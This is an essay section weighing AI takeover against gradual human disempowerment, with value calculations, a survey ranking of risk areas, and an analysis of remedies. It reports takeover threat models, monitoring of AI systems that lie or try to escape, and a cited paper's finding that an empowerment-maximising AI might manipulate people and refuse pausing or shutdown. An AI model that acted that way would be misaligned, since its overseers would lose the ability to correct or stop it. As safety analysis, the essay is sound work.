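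Takeover and replacement can have different values of *v*, for reasons discussed earlier. Suppose takeover has a 6% chance and a *v* of 0.2, while replacement has a 4% chance and a *v* of 0.7. The expected losses are 4.8% and 1.2%, so takeover is four times as serious. But someone who thinks market competition would leave only unconscious machines might give replacement a *v* of 0 and takeover a *v* of 0.3. The expected losses would then be almost the same, at 4.2% for takeover and 4% for replacement.

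These sums leave out the harm to people who live through the change. They also measure how bad each problem is, but not how much good anyone could do by working on it. Take the original figures again, with *v* at 0.5:

- Halving the risk of total extinction gains 0.5 percentage points.
- Cutting the chance that AI inherits from 10% to 9% also gains 0.5 points.
- Raising *v* from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 1 point.
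- Making human-led futures 5% better gains about 4.5 points, because they have an 89% chance of happening.

The last gain is the largest, but under maxipok it wouldn't count, because it doesn't change the probability of an existential catastrophe.

### The case against maxipok

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi base their objection on this gap. In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. Such a government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all later civilisation 5% less valuable.

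Their way of working out such cases separates two effects. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript *b* stands for doing nothing useful, and *x* for the action under consideration. The action changes expected value by

(*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> + *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>)

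The first term is the gain from making the future safer, and the second is the gain from making it better. For the world government, the sum is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Under maxipok, governments should create it, even though the future would be 4% worse in expectation.

The same problem affects AI scenarios with middling values of *v*. An existential catastrophe has to reduce humanity's potential drastically, and it isn't clear whether losing half of it counts. If losing half doesn't count, a follower of maxipok who put *v* at 0.5 would have no reason to prevent AI from inheriting the world, even if this was very likely.

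Bostrom suggested that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. If it is true, there are no middling futures to worry about, and almost all that matters is moving from the bad group to the good one. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe it.

One objection is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was morally best and not care, or could refuse to hear the arguments in case they changed his mind.

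Another objection is that value might have an upper limit. A hundred billion very happy people living at peace on a restored Earth could be close to the best possible future, so most civilisations that survived would reach a future about that good. The reply is that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures would then range from very good to almost unlimitedly bad, so making a terrible one slightly less terrible would matter a lot.

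The third is that the best use of energy and matter might be a thousand times better than nearly any other, which would make all other futures close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they point out that different groups may divide up space. If a tenth of resources went to people who pursued the best use, the future would be worth roughly a tenth of the maximum, and its value would rise gradually as their share grew.

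A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, arguing that most lock-ins that move civilisation away from the best outcomes might leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had, which would make them existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok would again support much of MacAskill and Assadi's agenda, and researchers applying the rule would need to study values and institutions as well as ways everyone could die.

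Forethought's *Against Maxipok* proposes that longtermists replace the rule with work on "grand challenges", meaning events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. AI inheritance and total extinction would both qualify under the table's figures when *v* is 0.5. A decision about which groups may settle other star systems might also qualify. The threshold is a useful reminder that extinction isn't the only thing that matters, but it does little to rank the many problems that meet it.

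### Can anyone improve the future deliberately?

MacAskill argues that we may have more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely. His model multiplies the chance that we survive by the value of the future if we do. Suppose, using invented figures, that we have a 75% chance of surviving and that the future would then reach 20% of its potential. The expected value is 0.15. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.2, but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.75.

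This compares perfect success in both cases, but people may know much more about how to avoid a catastrophe than about how to create a near-perfect civilisation. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that it's unclear how much progress people can make on improving the future. He therefore isn't confident that this work deserves higher priority than survival, rather than roughly equal priority.

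Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, used more extreme numbers at the symposium. He supposed a 90% chance of extinction and a best possible future 1,000 times as good as the default one. Removing the risk would multiply expected value by 10, while securing the best future if we survive would multiply it by 1,000. John wrote 100 for the second figure, apparently because he measured the two gains from different starting points. With the corrected figure, preventing extinction would have to be more than 100 times easier to be the better choice.

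Colbourn questioned why surviving now should mean giving up the better future. If people survive, their descendants can try to improve things later, with more time and knowledge. John's example rules this out by assuming that the default future stays a thousandth as good as the best one. Colbourn also thinks extinction is so close that efforts to improve the long run won't have time to work. If so, that would be a strong reason to deal with AI first, even for someone who accepted John's numbers.

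MacAskill argues that work on survival will attract plenty of support anyway, because people don't want to die. The US government values each death avoided at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point cut in the chance that everyone in the country dies would be worth more than $1 trillion. Few people have a similar personal interest in how distant star systems are governed, so an extra researcher might achieve more by working on that question. Tremlett doubts that a figure designed for much smaller decisions can support this calculation. The point about self-interest seems sound without the calculation, but it applies less well to replacement, which could take centuries and kill nobody.

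### Would anything except extinction have lasting effects?

Most attempts to change the distant future fail. Founders of empires and religions often meant their rules to last forever, but later generations usually changed or forgot them. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that actions tend to "wash out" in this way, sometimes within years and almost always over millennia. Extinction looks like an exception because nobody can reverse it. She therefore wasn't sure, in May 2026, that extreme concentration of power among humans was comparable in importance to risks that might kill everyone.

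Hutchinson counts misaligned AI among the extinction risks because its goals might leave no room for people. But the wash-out objection is a problem for anyone who worries about AI mainly because of its long-run effects. If values and institutions fade over time, an AI civilisation's should too. After a million years it might be impossible to tell whether a civilisation had begun with humans or with machines, and a takeover would have made no lasting difference to how good the world was.

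MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the right rule is to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, which they call Max-PS. Under that rule, work on AI alignment would lose its priority, because civilisation would continue even if AI killed every human. Ord, by contrast, put alignment at the top of his list in *The Precipice*. Someone who still wants to put takeover first for the sake of the far future has to accept that who is in charge, like total extinction, can be permanent.

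MacAskill and Assadi think several things could last, because AI may make lock-in possible in two ways. First, an AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but an AI system could store copies of itself in many places and compare them to check that its goals hadn't changed. Second, a dictator's grip on power could become permanent in stages. Ten years in office might give him time to secure twenty more, during which he might get an AGI that kept his regime going forever.

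Space settlement is the other way an early outcome could be locked in. Star systems are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, for instance by surrounding it with dust or threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of the stars could then last as long as the stars do. Hutchinson thinks this is more plausible than many other lock-ins, but she expects later spacecraft to overtake the first ones, which would make an early start less decisive unless technology was advancing very quickly.

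She has similar reservations about AI-enforced regimes. She accepts that dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's death and that AI might make rulers immortal. But new technology has also overturned many regimes, and AI will probably produce a lot of it. She also doubts her own intuitions, because a world with superintelligence could be so different that past failures are a poor guide to what people could lock in.

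At the symposium, Mogensen raised the wash-out objection and asked whether MacAskill's case depended on lock-in soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. Neither based his answer on a calculation. MacAskill also thinks that events before a lock-in could matter through a chain of effects. For example, today's attitudes to digital minds might shape a law that later becomes permanent.

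Preventing extinction doesn't automatically have lasting effects either. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century forever, civilisation would last 99 more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add only one. Preventing extinction now would save the whole future only if we are in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now and later falls close to zero. *Charting the precipice* describes a common version of this view, in which aligned AI removes most other threats and then helps civilisation spread beyond Earth.

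Even a small chance of lasting safety may be enough to make preventing extinction very valuable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, suggests that 5% or 10% could be a reasonable estimate of the chance that something secures long-term survival. If survivors have a 5% chance of going on for a billion years, preventing a 1% risk of extinction gains 500,000 years in expectation.

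The same reasoning helps the case for lock-in. Ben Millwood, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, pointed out that if spreading through space could protect civilisation from extinction, it might protect ideas and social structures too. Someone can still think survival is easier to make permanent than a constitution. But anyone who accepts a 5% chance of permanent safety as decisive can't consistently dismiss a 5% chance of permanent tyranny as speculation.

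### What one group ranked first

Hutchinson thinks longtermists have shifted noticeably towards risks that wouldn't kill everyone, and she gives several reasons that might justify this. AI systems understand what people want better than many expected ten years ago, which makes alignment look more promising. AI may also be improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but too fast for governments to respond. And she thinks the US government is less willing to pass safety laws, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than people might have hoped.

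In reply, MacAskill shared a survey he had run at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. It asked participants to imagine allocating a highly capable person who could work on any problem, and to rank nine areas. The combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
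5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade
9. The governance of space

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit's attendees. If two or three had answered differently, the order might have changed.

The question was also about where one more person would help most, so the ranking doesn't show that participants thought a human power grab was more dangerous than an AI takeover. A larger problem can rank lower if many people already work on it, and MacAskill estimates that AI safety gets between ten and a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, from people in the same movement. Replacement wasn't listed by name and could come under either of the areas tied for third place, so nobody can tell from the survey how seriously participants took it.

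### If people alive today come first

Someone who cares mainly about people now alive can ignore *v* and consider only how many of them die early and how well the rest live. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity in expectation, which is roughly Greenblatt's estimate. The expected loss is then 5% of the people alive, compared with 1% for a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone.

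On this view, extinction also has no special status. A 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a fifth of the world is as bad as a 1% chance of one that kills everybody. Slow replacement becomes a much lower priority because it kills nobody early, while ageing and ordinary disease become higher priorities because they kill tens of millions of people every year.

Barnett uses this to question the case for delaying AI. He describes the standard argument as the claim that a delay would lower existential risk, and that even a small reduction is worth far more than what people lose by waiting. He again replies that civilisation would continue under AI, and infers that the case for delay usually rests on a preference for the human species. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, such as by showing that AI systems wouldn't be conscious, but says that people rarely do.

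He is right that the argument needs a premise about the value of the AI's future, but that premise can be very weak. In the billion-year example, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of the future. If it lowers the chance that AI inherits by one percentage point, it gains 0.01 × (1 − *v*), so the delay is worth it unless *v* is above 0.999999. Even someone who expected machines to do 99% as well as people should be willing to wait.

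So for an impartial longtermist, Barnett's conclusion requires *v* to be almost exactly 1, or higher. He argues that an AI civilisation might turn out much better than ours or much worse. This is a reason not to assume that *v* is below 1, but the two possibilities are very unlikely to balance to within one part in a million. Delay is harmful in the long run if *v* is even slightly above 1 and very valuable if it is slightly below, and Barnett's argument doesn't establish which is true.

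His case against delay is stronger for people alive now. He assumes that advanced AI would lead to medicine that prevents all deaths, and that about 68 million people would die each year without it. On those assumptions, 680 million people, or about 8.3% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. If the pause cut the risk of everyone dying from 2% to 1%, it would save only about 82 million lives in expectation.

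The answer depends heavily on those assumptions. On his figures, a pause breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year. One critic accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one point a year. If AI medicine could prevent only a quarter of deaths, the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.2 points a year. Age also matters, since Barnett cites figures that put a 25-year-old American man's chance of dying before 45 at only about 4.3%.

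Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, going ahead lowers life expectancy only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 97%. For example, if an average person has 40 years left but would have 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely, a 3% chance of safe arrival gives an expected 42 years. That model ignores how the benefits are shared and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as the coming one. His later models include such factors, and for many settings the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

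In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom hasn't necessarily abandoned maxipok, since that rule applies only to someone pursuing the impartial good. The paper explicitly leaves out the question of how to minimise existential risk, and Bostrom says other factors would have to be considered before deciding which timing is best overall.

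## Which research and policy work helps against which scenario?

Most work on AI risk tries to give AI systems acceptable goals or to catch them when they misbehave. This could prevent a takeover, but it does much less to prevent a replacement, where the systems already do what their owners ask.

| Kind of work | Effect on takeover | Effect on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Helps, by removing AI systems' reasons to seize power | Mixed: people get honest advice, but they also delegate more to systems they trust |
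| Evaluation and monitoring | Helps, by exposing dangerous behaviour while people can still stop it | Very little, because obedient systems pass the tests |
| Slower development | Helps, by giving safety research time to catch up | Delays it, and helps lastingly only if people use the time to change laws and institutions |
| Measures of human influence | Little for a sudden takeover, some for a slow one | Helps, by warning people while they can still reverse the loss |
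| Ownership and taxation of AI | Very little, since an AI in power could ignore both | Helps people keep an income, but may leave them dependent on the state |
| Democratic safeguards | Some, by making it harder for a few officials to hand AI dangerous powers | Helps, by keeping a way for people to take decisions back |
| Limits on delegation | Helps, by keeping AI away from weapons and power grids | Helps while governments enforce them, but rewards whoever ignores them |
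| International coordination | Helps, by reducing the pressure to deploy unsafe systems first | Helps, by protecting countries that hold back, but could lead to a global tyranny |
| AI welfare research | Mixed: well-treated systems may have less reason to resist, but sympathy could stop people switching off a dangerous one | Mixed: it could lead to better successors, but legal rights for AI could speed displacement |

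Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one route to catastrophe can leave others open, and that misaligned systems and competition between companies may need different safeguards.

### Safer systems and more time

Testers can check before release whether a system lies to them or tries to escape, and developers can watch for the same behaviour afterwards. OpenAI missed several warnings before the July 2026 breach, so better monitoring might have stopped it earlier. These checks would find nothing in the displacement scenario, which doesn't involve systems lying or trying to escape.

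People disagree about whether alignment would also prevent replacement. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, defended the paper's claim that alignment isn't enough in an August 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* presents gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and as one that humans probably wouldn't survive for long.

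A commenter on that essay was more hopeful about corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its user. Such a system would be an extension of the person using it, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair. Corrigibility is a good answer to the worry that people will lose their own judgement to an independent agent, but it doesn't help a translator whose employer has such a system and no longer needs her, even if she has an equally good one at home. The commenter also conceded that corrigibility was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

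Slower development helps more broadly. Hutchinson notes that pausing AI development would give the world time to prepare for many different risks, and that good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies would help people find out about those risks. During a two-year pause, safety researchers could run experiments to help prevent loss of control, and voters could demand lasting protections against replacement while employers and governments still need people. If voters didn't, the same competition would resume afterward, and the pause would only delay replacement by two years.

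### Remedies for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy: measuring human influence, strengthening it, limiting the influence of AI, and aligning society as a whole.

Researchers could measure the share of income that goes to workers, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and whether people can still understand new laws without AI help. In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and colleagues, published a list of research projects that includes building a set of such indicators. He warns that people may start improving the numbers instead of the thing they measure. For example, a ministry could report that a person approves every decision when one clerk signs 2,000 of them in an eight-hour day, spending about 14 seconds on each. Relying on governments to use these statistics is also a problem, because some may prefer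 their citizens to have less influence.

Researchers have made more progress measuring disempowerment in individuals than in institutions. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, was the first to do so on a large scale. It found users who appeared to follow AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions. The potential for disempowerment also rose over time in user-submitted feedback, though the researchers couldn't say why. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) cites HumanAgencyBench, which evaluates how well AI assistants support human agency. Neither the study nor the benchmark would show whether a city council could still run its tax system without AI.

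AHA Labs, a small new research group, claims that as of 2026 there is no reliable way to measure or monitor gradual disempowerment. The group has an interest in saying so, because it wants to develop one. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, saying that the concept still needs a formal definition in that setting. The paper suggests that studies following military systems over several years might detect a loss of human control before the worst effects. It also recommends research into which judgements people still make better than AI, so that armies can make good use of those judgements.

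Proposals for limiting AI's influence include requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ability to own assets. Governments could also tax AI-generated revenue and use the proceeds to support people's participation in the economy. Most such rules reduce efficiency, so firms and countries that avoid them gain an advantage. Douglas calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term".

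A rule that doctors must approve every prescription shows why. As long as doctors catch mistakes that an AI misses, the rule makes patients safer and keeps doctors in practice. If the AI became so good that doctors mostly added delays and mistakes of their own, more patients would die because of the rule, and patients might campaign to abolish it. The rule would still have given people time, but by then they would need a better reason for institutions to listen to them.

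If every citizen held shares in AI companies, people could have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget, but they would still need courts willing to protect their property. Douglas complains that many existing models assume property rights will hold, whereas he expects that by default they won't. He wants researchers to study how these rights have broken down in the past and how to make them more robust.

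The third remedy, strengthening human influence, includes faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Douglas hopes AI could also mediate disputes, prove its own neutrality, or let people reveal one relevant fact without exposing everything else about themselves. He thinks perfect bargaining between AI delegates would greatly reduce many, though not all, existential risks.

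Some of this work has begun. *For researchers*, from an organisation that works on AI and democracy, offers a regularly updated map of gaps in "democratic capabilities". The organisation promises to direct funding towards research on those gaps. *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, a page from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, sets out questions about where teams of people and AI could compete with AI alone. Drago previously co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that built AI models aligned to individual users to combat disempowerment.

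Teams of people and AI would be easier to protect if developers designed systems to complement people. Douglas recommends tests that score the whole team, because developers tend to improve whatever a popular test measures. But he says it is harder to train an AI to ask useful questions than to train it to make users think it has done what they wanted, and that tests with real people are expensive. Design also has limits. Chess players working with computers could once beat computers playing alone, but the best programs now leave a human partner very little to add.

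System-wide alignment, the least developed of the four remedies, aims to keep companies, governments, cultures and AI systems serving people as they influence one another. Douglas argues that giving individuals more power wouldn't be enough, because institutions also shape what individuals want, and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. He would like a theory that explains, for instance, why the US constitution hasn't led to a centralisation of power, and suggests extending game theory to agents made up of other agents, such as companies made up of people.

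His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI systems approaching human-level general intelligence to solve this problem. If he is right, the deepest remedy for replacement depends on the main remedy for takeover working first. It would also arrive late, when people might already have handed over a good deal of work to those systems.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours says in its profile of the problem that it is unclear what anyone could do about it, and recommends that more people try to clarify this. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper thought it might be better to work directly on the assumptions whose failure would be disastrous in many scenarios than to attempt something "systemic". This would probably be easier to start, but separate fixes could still move the problem elsewhere,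 as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Should one authority restrain competition?

In 2004, Bostrom considered two ways to keep competition from eliminating the kinds of minds we value. The first was to stop more ruthless competitors from arising. He rejected this because it might require freezing society, with no experiments or new ways of living, and because some people alive today would already give up all their leisure to get ahead. The second was to change the conditions of competition so that valued ways of life can succeed.

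His main suggestion is to tax outsourcing to mindless programs and subsidise the minds we want to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of accounts and a lesson each cost 100 from a person, while an AI can do the accounts for 20 and the lesson for 80. Banning AI would make both cost 100. A tax of 30 on each piece of AI work would raise the AI prices to 50 and 110, so companies would automate their accounts but schools would keep their teachers. If AI could later give the lesson for 40, the tax would have to rise above 60 to have the same effect.

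A neighbouring country without the tax would then pay 40 for lessons that cost 100 in the country with the tax, and could spend the difference on factories or weapons. This is why Bostrom thinks a single country can't solve the problem. Even if it suppressed selection within its borders, it would still face selection between countries. A government that foresaw this might abandon its subsidies before it fell behind.

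He therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with just one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control this process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a benevolent superintelligent machine or even a moral code widespread enough to enforce itself. It needn't interfere much in daily life, and could allow people to experiment as long as they didn't threaten its basic rules.

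A singleton could also help prevent a takeover by enforcing safety rules everywhere. But if the singleton were a machine, people would have to solve alignment before creating it, or the system they built to prevent replacement could itself take over.

Even a well-designed world government might not prevent replacement. Douglas asks how much of the problem it would solve, since people inside governments also compete, for instance by flattering their superiors and buying votes. Some technologies, like certain drugs, can also make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage. A world government would remove rivalry between states, but its officials could still come to depend on AI advisers they didn't understand.

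Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. People under a dictator today can sometimes flee abroad, and dictatorships sometimes lose wars or fall behind their neighbours. A world dictatorship would leave people no other country to flee to and would have no neighbouring states to defeat or outcompete it. The surveillance and lie detection that Bostrom thinks might help a singleton form could also help a tyrant find every opponent. He leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now.

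A treaty setting a common minimum tax on AI work would be much less dangerous than a world government, and governments could leave it if it went wrong. But competition could return if they left. The chapter list of Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours suggests that better global coordination may be the best bet. Starting with narrow treaties seems sensible, since people could learn how much coordination they need before creating an authority they could never remove.

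### When one remedy undermines another

More reliable AI can lead to much more delegation. Suppose a ministry tolerates ten serious AI mistakes a year. If its system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 decisions, the ministry can delegate 10,000 decisions a year to it. If engineers reduce the rate to one in 100,000, the ministry can delegate a million. The number of serious mistakes stays the same, but officials make 990,000 fewer decisions a year.

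Alignment could still be well worth having. If it cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 2%, and the extra delegation raised the chance of replacement from 4% to 9%, the total risk would fall from 14% to 11%. The chance of replacement might rise somewhat even without extra delegation. AI can't peacefully replace people it has already overthrown, so preventing takeovers leaves more futures in which replacement could occur.

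A different drawback of building human power into an AI's goals is that the AI might resist its operators in order to protect that power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a system that tries to increase a measure of people's power to achieve their goals, while sharing that power fairly between individuals and over time. Such a system would have a reason not to let people become helpless, which an ordinary obedient system lacks. But according to the paper, it might manipulate people's beliefs, and might sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

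AI welfare research creates a conflict over rights. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has developed a Digital Consciousness Model that combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. It has also estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. If AI ever inherits the world, such work could help people avoid choosing successors that feel nothing or suffer constantly.

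The effect on replacement would depend on which rights AI systems received. A law against cruelty to conscious AI systems might require very little of people. Property rights would contradict the proposal to restrict AI ownership of assets, and giving votes to systems that can copy themselves could quickly leave humans in a minority. A right not to be deleted would have an intermediate effect. For example, a city that wanted to take its tax assessments back from a conscious AI might have to keep paying for the computers that ran the AI. Storing the system safely and promising to restart it later might be a reasonable compromise, but only if being stored didn't harm it.

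If AI systems were conscious, denying them any rights could be a terrible injustice and might give them a reason to resist. A careful policy could protect them from suffering well before it gave them political power. People would have to accept that withholding that power might still be unfair to the systems.

Centralising AI development may involve the hardest trade-off. Douglas guesses that putting it in a single nationalised laboratory would make misuse less likely and reduce racing, which would lower the risk of misaligned AI. But it might make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power over the state. Society would probably also get less practice at defending itself against AI, because fewer people would have used it.

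Hadshar (2025) writes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns even 1% of the world's GDP, and that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. A single laboratory that controlled the most capable AI could dramatically change this distribution of power. Concentrating control in this way might not even reduce the risk of AI takeover. A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a dictator might give an AI system more and more control to stay in power, making it easier for the system to seize the rest.

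Governments could reduce this danger by sharing control of the laboratory among several countries and giving independent courts access to it. These checks would slow decisions, which may be acceptable if the countries have also agreed not to race. If they haven't, each will be tempted to remove the checks.

### How researchers and money are divided

The available figures show far more people working on takeover than on many other AI risks, but they don't count work on replacement separately. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control at about 1,000, and the number working on many other AI risks in the tens. It doesn't say whether gradual disempowerment is one of those other risks.

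*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the wider field in full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

A commenter thought the total was probably a significant underestimate because it left out dozens of organisations that do some AI safety work. The second row can't be assigned to one scenario, because drafting a treaty on AI might reduce the risk of both, while designing rules for safety tests would mainly help against takeover.

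In the comments on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on AI-enabled concentration of human power. We can't use that estimate to work out how much goes to preventing replacement either.

80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration among its core problems, and gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds under "emerging priorities". *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* says researchers still need to understand how much of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from power grabs and how much from gradual disempowerment. Until they do, it's hard to say how to divide a budget between the two.

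An equal division wouldn't necessarily be right, because takeover could happen sooner and alignment researchers have systems to test now. Some people also argue that society will have strong incentives to address gradual disempowerment anyway, so extra effort should go elsewhere. Douglas lists this among the objections that deserve a proper answer. The argument is plausible for job losses, which voters notice quickly, but weaker for a slow loss of influence over institutions that still provide good services.

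An additional researcher might nevertheless achieve more on replacement, because so much of the basic work has not been done. Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours. If he is roughly right, a few dozen more people could quickly find out which indicators are worth collecting and which historical cases are relevant. They would then have to turn those findings into something a government or company had a reason to adopt.
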